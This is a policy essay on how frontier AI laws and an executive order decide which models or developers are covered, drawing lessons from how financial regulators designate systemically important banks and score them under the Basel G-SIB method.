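# Legal triggers for frontier AI duties: lessons from how financial regulators designate systemically important firms

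## What a coverage trigger does, and how finance came to use designation

A coverage trigger is the legal test that determines whether a firm or product is subject to particular duties. Most regulatory statutes contain one. For example, American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall outside one of the coverage tests in the Fair Labor Standards Act and so do not owe its record-keeping duties. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its heaviest duties only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators must now specify which frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), or which developers, owe duties that the rest of the industry does not.

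Financial regulators have worked on a similar problem since the 2008 crisis. They wanted stricter rules for systemically important firms, those whose failure could seriously damage the wider financial system, and needed a way to identify them. Some of the triggers they chose are formulas. Others rely on designation, an official decision that a named firm falls under the stricter rules. The record since then includes lawsuits, avoidance and changes in policy, which makes it useful to anyone drafting a trigger for AI.

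### Proxies and the two kinds of error

Many triggers work through a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. For AI, the usual quantity so far is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

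Coverage triggers usually measure a proxy for what lawmakers care about. With banks, lawmakers worry about the harm a collapse would do to everyone else, and total assets serve as a proxy for that harm because the figure is already in the bank's accounts. Training compute is likewise a proxy for dangerous capability. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a threshold also sets a sharp cutoff on something that usually varies by degree.

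A trigger is overinclusive when it covers harmless firms and underinclusive when it misses dangerous ones. Lowering a threshold catches more of both, and raising it catches fewer. Only a proxy that tracks the danger more closely can reduce both errors at once.

A rule about airline pilots shows why a regulator might choose a crude proxy. In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting commercial flights. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, the FAA accepted that the rule would ground some pilots who were still fit. But the ability to fly tends to decline with age, and no test at the time could measure it well enough in individual pilots. The agency apparently judged that the cost of retiring fit pilots and training their replacements was small compared with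 the risk of an airline accident. Pay and benefit packages that allowed for retirement at 60 then further reduced the cost to pilots. The case for using age would have been a good deal weaker if a reliable test of fitness had become available.

Proxies also have practical advantages. Bommasani and colleagues suggest checking three things about any candidate quantity: when it first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure in a way everyone accepts, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and observe its effect on society only after release. Timing matters because a developer who learns only after release that it had a duty to handle training data with certain care can no longer meet that duty. On verification, they cite New York, where experience with an earlier AI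 policy suggests that letting companies decide for themselves whether they are in scope can lead to very little visible compliance.

### Precise rules and open standards

A numerical threshold is what lawyers call a rule, a requirement whose content is settled before anyone acts. The alternative is a standard, a broadly worded test such as "reasonable care", whose content officials or judges decide later, case by case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in terms of costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out in advance what the law should require, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later applies the standard to what they did. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

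Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, an article of 1983, used the pilot case to show why no wording wins on every count. He compared three versions:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they fall within a set of tables, which list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

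Diver judged them by their transparency (whether the words have a settled meaning that everyone shares), their accessibility (whether people can apply them without great effort) and their congruence (whether the results match what the rulemaker wanted). The age limit is perfectly transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds good pilots and may leave some bad ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" seems to match the rulemaker's purpose, but officials will interpret it differently. The tables may be both objective and accurate, but they are laborious to use.

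Diver thought that keeping the age limit but exempting unusually healthy pilots would mostly move the difficulty, because someone would then have to define "unusually healthy". That definition would be vague, arbitrary, or as cumbersome as the tables. Handling requests for exemption would also use up much of the effort that the simple rule was supposed to save. An open standard does not guarantee accuracy either, since officials can misapply it and burden harmless cases, just as a precise rule can if its line is drawn in the wrong place.

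It is harder to say which side does better against evasion. Diver held that transparent rules discourage it because officials can enforce them easily. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, pointed to the opposite effect, in which people devise complicated schemes to get round simple legal commands, as they do with taxes, and more complex law can reduce this. The two claims are compatible if we distinguish breaking a rule from arranging one's affairs to fall outside it. A pilot cannot easily hide having turned sixty, but a company can split itself in two, or sell a division, and then truthfully report a figure below the threshold. For large firms with good lawyers, this kind of rearrangement is probably the bigger danger.

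Whether a precise rule or an open standard is better depends on the kind of decision it governs. Diver expected precise rules where officials handle many small cases, because arguing over each one would be unworkable. He expected open standards in licensing, where decisions are fewer, the facts are complicated, and officials must predict future conduct. Designating systemically important firms closely resembles licensing in these respects, yet regulators did not always rely on open standards.

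### Three systems after 2008

On 15 and 16 September 2008, four very large American financial firms, none of them an ordinary deposit-taking bank, collapsed or needed rescue. Schwarcz and Zaring recount the sequence in *Regulation by Threat*. On the 15th, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and another, Merrill Lynch, agreed to a cut-price sale. On the 16th, the insurer AIG accepted an $85 billion bailout that gave the federal government 79.9 percent of the company. That day the Reserve Primary Fund, a large money market fund of the kind investors treat almost as cash, also "broke the buck", meaning its shares fell below the dollar that investors expected to get back.

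Regulators concluded that the biggest banks needed stricter rules than other banks, and that rules for banks alone would miss much of the danger. Three separate systems resulted, each with a different kind of trigger.

The international system covers global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors from many countries, scores banks each year. According to its *Global systemically important banks* page, a sample of banks report a set of indicators, and those whose combined score exceeds a cut-off are listed and sorted into "buckets" by score. Supervisors may also use their judgment to place a bank in a bucket that its score alone would not give it. Size is only one factor. Liner explains in *Understanding SIFIs* (systemically important financial institutions) that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are on the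 list because of their dealings with other financial firms, their business abroad and their huge volumes of complex contracts. Bank of New York Mellon and State Street are on it because they hold assets for other institutions, a service that rivals could not quickly replace.

In the United States, Congress chose a much blunter test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, treated every bank with more than $50 billion in assets as systemically important. Liner counted 38 such banks, the largest about 50 times the size of the smallest. Critics objected that the threshold caught regional banks with little trading business. Defenders said that such a bank could still do wide damage if it failed in bad times. The main threshold has since risen to $250 billion.

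Congress set no threshold for financial companies other than banks. Instead, it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of the country's leading financial regulators, and gave it power to designate individual firms after reviewing each one. By 2017 FSOC had designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital, the financing arm of General Electric, had $508 billion in assets, about ten times the bank threshold. That threshold did not apply to savings and loan companies, a category that included GE Capital, so designation was the only way to bring it under comparable rules.

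Complaints about the American triggers closely follow Diver's trade-off. According to Liner, banks objected that largely objective criteria missed important differences between them, while nonbanks objected that mostly subjective criteria made the outcome too hard to predict. In 2017, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee went further, arguing that practically any nonbank could meet FSOC's test and that this left the council free to pick its targets inconsistently.

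Schwarcz and Zaring defend the vagueness. They argue that FSOC cannot identify dangerous firms precisely and that its critics are wrong to demand that it do so. In their view, the power to designate works as a threat. If companies knew exactly where the threshold was, they could take every risk that fell short of it, so an open standard gives them reason to be more cautious. The threat also gives existing regulators a reason to act, because a designation brings the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, into their area of authority. Schwarcz and Zaring concede that a power to surprise and penalise sounds at first like arbitrariness, and they recommend it only where risks are hard to identify and mistakes could be disastrous.

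This is a serious argument, but it depends on firms having some idea of what the regulator fears. GE Capital learned this from FSOC's designation decision, which focused on the company's dealings in short-term debt markets. GE Capital sold the operations concerned, and FSOC released it from designation in 2016. A firm that has received no such explanation has less guidance on what to change.

### What follows from designation

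The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities and publishes the yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), names four consequences of being listed (FSB 2025). The bank must hold a higher capital buffer, meaning more of its funding must come from shareholders, who absorb losses first. It must also meet a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, which requires enough capital and suitable long-term debt to cover the costs of its own failure. It must take part in planning for its resolution, the orderly winding-up or restructuring of a failed bank, and senior regulators regularly review whether the plan would work. Supervisors also expect more of its risk management, data and internal controls.

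The capital buffer is the easiest of these to quantify. The November 2026 list, as reported in Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), has 29 banks, with sixteen in the lowest bucket, seven in the second, five in the third and only JP Morgan Chase in the fourth. Two banks changed buckets. France's BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG) moved down from the second to the first. BNP Paribas now faces a surcharge of 2 percent and MUFG 1 percent, according to Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026). The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans and investments more heavily. Moving from the second bucket to the third adds half a percentage point, so BNP Paribas will need another €500 million of shareholders' money for every €100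 billion of these assets.

Large American banks have faced similar requirements under Dodd-Frank. According to Liner, they have had to hold extra capital and enough liquid assets to meet 30 days of cash needs, undergo yearly stress tests against a hypothetical crisis, and write a "living will" that sets out how to take the firm apart if it fails. Designation also puts a nonbank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which may know its business less well than its usual regulator does.

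No firm wants to be designated, and avoiding it can be worth selling businesses or going to court. AIG had shrunk to about half its pre-crisis size by the time FSOC released it in 2017. MetLife sued, and a federal district court overturned its designation in 2016. Shrinking to escape designation is not always a failure of the system, since one purpose of the extra capital charge for the largest banks was to make them either build up capital or get smaller. The system fails when a firm lowers the number the regulator measures without also reducing the danger.

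### The parallel with frontier AI

Bommasani and colleagues cite the $250 billion threshold for banks as a precedent when they discuss thresholds for AI, and the comparison is worth taking further. Both fields have few firms at the top. Their examples of frontier models in March 2025 came from eight developers, and the G-SIB list has 29 banks, so regulators in either field could examine each firm individually. In both fields, much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders. A bank's shareholders do not pay for the recession that its collapse may cause, and an AI developer would not bear all the harm if someone used its model in a serious attack. Experts disagree about how likely such harms from AI are, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, but some of the harms could be irreversible.

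Financial and AI regulation are most alike in that both try to detect something hard to measure. Regulators cannot read a firm's systemic importance off its balance sheet, and it becomes fully clear only when the firm fails. Dangerous capability is a little easier to assess, because evaluators can at least give a model tasks and watch what it does. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds based on such tests as promising because they target the risk itself, but leave open which tests are trustworthy enough. They conclude that training compute may work best as an easy first filter that picks out candidates for closer study. FSOC's early procedure for nonbanks worked in much the same way. A company with more than $50 billion in assets and at least one other warning sign, such as large derivative liabilities, went on to a review that relied more on judgment at each stage.

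## How AI laws and bills decide who is covered

Four triggers for frontier AI matter most at the end of 2026. One is in the European Union's AI Act, and laws in California, New York and Illinois share another. The third is in a bill before the US House of Representatives, and the fourth is in an executive order that President Trump signed in June. All except the one in the executive order begin with training compute.

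As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁵. That is the EU threshold, and the American ones are ten times higher.

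### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, whichever product it is used in. Such a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This test is relative, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. It does not depend on any particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. On a literal reading, a model that led the field in 2024 stops meeting the definition once newer models far surpass it, even though it still has the abilities that worried people in 2024.

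Article 51 calls for technical tools, indicators and benchmarks to evaluate high-impact capabilities but names none, so coverage probably depends mostly on the Act's compute presumption. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. According to the Act's recitals, the total includes work done before release to make the model more capable, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). The provider counts the operations and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does so, it may argue that its model is an exception.

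The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the amount of training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the estimated cost, time or energy used in training
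- the kinds of input and output the model handles (text, images, biological sequences and so on), and the state of the art for each kind
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
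- the number of registered end users

The first three items describe what went into the model, only the fourth and fifth describe what it can do, and the last two describe how widely it has spread. The annex lists topics to consider but gives no weights and, apart from the figure of 10,000 business users, no cut-offs, so two officials could apply it to the same model and disagree.

All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Systemic-risk status adds heavier duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties, but not if the model has systemic-risk status. These rules have applied since August 2025. Under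 the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of this resembles the financial systems. There is a numerical first filter, a public authority that can name a specific case the filter missed, a list of factors to guide it, and a published list of the results, which the Commission must keep up to date. The timing differs a little from FSOC's procedure for nonbanks, in which a company that met the first-stage tests had no new duties until the council designated it. A model that crosses 10²⁵ operations is in the riskier class straight away, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. In this respect the Act is nearer to the old $50 billion test for American banks, though it also lets providers contest the classification and lets the Commission designate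 models below the threshold. The Commission also designates models rather than firms, unlike financial regulators.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

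The law therefore uses compute to decide which developers it covers and places more duties on those with high revenue. Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

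New York's RAISE Act now uses a similar test. As the legislature first passed it in 2025, the act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that threshold with revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration for large developers has already opened, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 report in The Paypers. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee them.

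Illinois uses the same thresholds in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

In all three states, developers apply the test to themselves. This is fairly easy, since a company knows its revenue and has good records of its own compute. Revenue is a decent proxy for whether a company can afford compliance staff and auditors, but a poor one for how dangerous its models are. A small company with an extremely capable model has fewer duties than a large company with an ordinary frontier model until the small company's revenue reaches the threshold.

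These laws do refer to levels of capability, but only in the duties they place on developers who are already covered. California requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. If it sets them too high, the state can read them but has no capability threshold of its own to compare them with.

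### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, would replace much of this with one national test. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

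The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California in its definition of a frontier model. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications again count towards it. The bill then sorts developers into tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a frontier model or started to. They must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and notify the Department of Commerce of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
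- **Large frontier developers** have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. They must also publish and follow a risk framework, undergo an independent audit every year, register with the department, and send it a summary of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports on them at least every six months.

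An auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own framework, while a verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. Only very large developers would face an outside judgement of adequacy.

The revenue and spending tests use totals for the preceding 36 months, including affiliates, and the company recalculates them on the first day of each month. The $50 million figure therefore averages less than $17 million a year, and the $5 billion figure about $1.7 billion. Because the window is long, one bad or carefully managed year is also less likely to change a company's tier than it would be under California's test.

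Adding spending to the test changes who is covered. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years while earning $100 million a year is not a large frontier developer in California, because its revenue is far below $500 million, but it would be one under the bill. Spending is probably the better proxy for danger, as it tracks the effort to make models more capable. However, the bill requires both amounts, so a laboratory that had spent the same $2 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This gap is odd in a law about catastrophic risk, particularly one that also covers the models companies use internally, because a model with no customers may still escape its developer's control or be stolen.

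The definitions close some obvious loopholes but may leave others open. AI-related development spending includes money for training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes. The list does not include the cost of running finished models for customers. The definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers companies linked by control "through an intermediary", whereas such definitions usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, it might exclude a subsidiary that a developer wholly and directly owns. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and a later draft could easily fix it.

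As in the states, each developer determines its own tier, rather than having an official assign it. The department would publish a list of the large developers that had registered, which would at least let outsiders notice who was missing. Officials would single out a particular model only in an emergency, when the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to suspend or restrict it.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The bill appears not to have advanced since July, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

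### Executive Order 14409

The remaining trigger is a model's ability at cyber operations, regardless of compute or company size. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments, acting partly through the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. The process measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director determines whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

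The order is slightly unclear about what the director determines. Its wording suggests that the director sets the threshold, but lawyers and analysts generally read it as including the decision on each model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that this decision belongs to the NSA director and not to a civilian body such as the Department of Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same person sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have no stake in the result because developers do not fund them, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, however, and the window for government access is already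 short.

On paper, designation leads to requests but imposes no duties. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners with the government. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

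Practice had already gone further than that before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill has a strong reason to agree to such requests, even if the order allows it to refuse. This may be why Conner (2026) describes the arrangement as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

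Even so, the order is the closest thing in American law or policy to a rule that names a capability level. It requires a test of a model's cyber ability and treats models differently if they score high enough. The EU's presumption and the American compute thresholds use compute to predict what a model can do, whereas the NSA is supposed to test the model itself. But a model might be dangerous in some other way, for instance by giving expert help with biological weapons, and still score too low on cyber tasks for the order to apply.

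### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August. An official confirmed this but did not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House chose not to release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

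On 4 August, officials discussed it at the White House with a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director expressed interest in access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The public therefore doesn't know what the threshold is or which companies have agreed to let the government test whether their models meet it.

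Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could train their models on public test questions, making the scores much less meaningful. Details of which cyber tasks worry the NSA might also help foreign governments. These reasons apply much less to the procedure, such as how a developer asks for a decision, how long the answer takes and what happens if the two sides disagree. In Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that such important technology should not have rules that are both secret and voluntary.

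Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. A developer has to build most of the model, hand it over and wait for an answer, which a compute threshold would not require. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could help developers as FSOC's explanation helped GE Capital decide what to sell, but it is unclear how much officials actually share.

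Smaller developers may be worse off than large ones, since the companies that reviewed the draft have at least seen the procedure. Twenty-eight organisations made this argument on 9 September in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. The signatories included Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, so the objection does not come only from people who want stricter regulation.

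A lawsuit has revealed a little more about the framework. The group Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner listed which models it covers among the open questions.

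The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September does not appear to have changed the trigger. It deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Its signatories agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither report mentions a threshold. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, a simple test that a company can easily avoid by not signing.

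Later steps have added deadlines but no new test for which models are covered. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Trump also told federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence", but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?*, found that this did not change the legal definition. As far as outsiders can tell, the NSA director still decides which models are covered, using a test that is not public.

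### The four triggers side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Trigger | Unit covered | What is measured | Who decides | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Model | Capabilities compared with the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; or the Annex XIII criteria | The provider counts compute and notifies; the Commission can designate | Threshold, criteria and list of models | In force |
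| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer, applying the test to itself | Thresholds | California in force; New York and Illinois from the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending over 36 months, with affiliates | The developer, applying the test to itself | Thresholds, and a list of registered large developers | Introduced July 2026; no later action reported |
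| Executive Order 14409 | Model | Performance on a classified cyber benchmark | The director of the NSA | The order itself; benchmark and threshold classified, framework unpublished as of mid-October | In effect, voluntary |

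## How global banks are scored

The Basel Committee uses a simple formula to identify global systemically important banks. A bank's score is roughly its average share of the business of the world's large banks, across five kinds of business. A bank with 2 percent of each scores 200. The cut-off is 130, and banks above it must hold more capital as their scores rise.

### Which banks report

The Basel Committee gathers figures from the world's 75 largest banks, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and any bank that a national supervisor adds. It measures size by total exposures, which count assets without discounting safer ones and include some off-balance-sheet commitments. The banks in this sample are the candidates for the G-SIB list, and the committee measures each one relative to the others by dividing its figures by the total for the whole sample.

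The figures cover the whole banking group worldwide, so a bank usually cannot lower its score by moving business between subsidiaries. Insurance subsidiaries are a partial exception, because they count fully towards only six of the 13 indicators. Leaving a form blank does not help either, because the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) require supervisors to estimate missing figures from public information, even in countries that make parts of the exercise voluntary.

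### Five categories and 13 indicators

Each category makes up 20 percent of the score. The percentages in the table are each indicator's weight in the total.

| Category | Indicators | Why the committee counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Rivals cannot quickly take over a very large bank's business, and its failure damages confidence |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims on foreigners (10%); liabilities to foreigners (10%) | Authorities in several countries must coordinate, and losses spread further |
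| Interconnectedness | Assets held against other financial firms (6.67%); liabilities to them (6.67%); securities the bank has issued (6.67%) | Distress passes from firm to firm through contracts |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody (6.67%); payments (6.67%); underwriting (3.33%); trading volume (3.33%) | Customers would struggle to get the same service elsewhere |
| Complexity | Level 3 assets (6.67%); securities held for trading or available for sale (6.67%); over-the-counter derivatives (6.67%) | A complicated bank takes longer and costs more to wind up |

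Assets under custody are securities that a bank looks after for clients. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate directly, without an exchange. The committee counts their notional amount, the sum used to calculate payments, which is usually much larger than the amount either side could lose. Level 3 assets have no usable market price, so the bank values them with its own models.

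All 13 indicators are amounts of money rather than ratios, so a bank that doubles its business doubles its figure on each one, however prudently it operates.

### From shares to a score

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000:

Indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures therefore gets 300 points for size. The committee calls these points basis points, or hundredths of a percent. It then averages the indicator scores within each category, and averages the five categories:

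Total score = (size + cross-jurisdictional activity + interconnectedness + substitutability, up to 500 + complexity) ÷ 5

The result is rounded to the nearest whole point. The standard is slightly inconsistent: it calls for a simple average within every category but gives underwriting and trading volume each half the weight of custody or payments. The weights fit a simple average if underwriting and trading volume are first averaged into one indicator.

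The committee capped the substitutability score at 500 in 2013, when it found that the category had more influence than intended on the results for banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. Without the cap, a bank that held 30 percent of all assets under custody would get 200 points from that indicator alone, enough to make it a G-SIB even if it did nothing else. With the cap, the whole category can add at most 100 points, so no bank can reach 130 on substitutability alone.

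Consider an invented bank with these category scores:

- size 180
- interconnectedness 150
- substitutability 700, which the cap reduces to 500
- complexity 200
- cross-jurisdictional activity 100

The five scores add up to 1,130 and average 226, which puts the bank in the lowest bucket. Without the cap, they would add up to 1,330 and average 266, one bucket higher. The cap therefore lowers the bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point. It also lets the bank take on much more custody business without raising its substitutability score, even though its customers would have fewer alternatives if it failed.

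The committee never seems to have regarded the cap as permanent. In the standard, it commits to looking for another way to measure substitutability at the next review so that the cap can be removed. In October 2026 the committee opened a consultation on the whole methodology (Basel Committee, 2026).

### The buckets and the 2026 list

Each bucket is 100 points wide. The list published on 25 November 2026 has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

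| Bucket | Score | Capital surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JP Morgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Groupe BPCE, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

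The score does not always settle the bucket, because supervisors can override it in exceptional cases.

Bucket 5, the highest, is empty by design. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point between the lower buckets but by a full point from bucket 4 to bucket 5, which gives JP Morgan Chase, in bucket 4, a strong reason not to grow into bucket 5. If a bank did reach bucket 5, the committee would add more buckets above it.

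A bank's capital requirement rises by half a percentage point when its score goes from 229 to 230, then stays the same until the score reaches 330. The sharp cutoff that any threshold creates therefore recurs every 100 points.

### Scores that depend on other banks

Because the score is an average of shares, a bank's score can change even when the bank itself doesn't. A bank with 2.2 percent of every sample total has a score of 220. If all the other banks shrink by 5 percent while it stays the same, its share rises to 2.31 percent and its score to 231, which moves it up a bucket. Similarly, a bank that trims its figures for the measurement date slightly raises every other bank's score.

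Exchange rates have a similar effect because the committee converts all figures into euros at the 31 December rate. Suppose that banks reporting in dollars make up a quarter of the sample and the dollar gains 10 percent against every other currency. Without any change in their business, an American bank's score would rise from 220 to 236 and a European bank's would fall from 235 to 229, so the two would swap buckets.

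Changes in the scores are hard to interpret because the scores are based on each bank's share of a total. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reported that the combined scores of Chinese banks had passed those of American banks for the first time, as American banks' scores for size and substitutability fell. This could have happened without the American banks shrinking, since their shares would also fall if Chinese banks grew faster or the dollar weakened.

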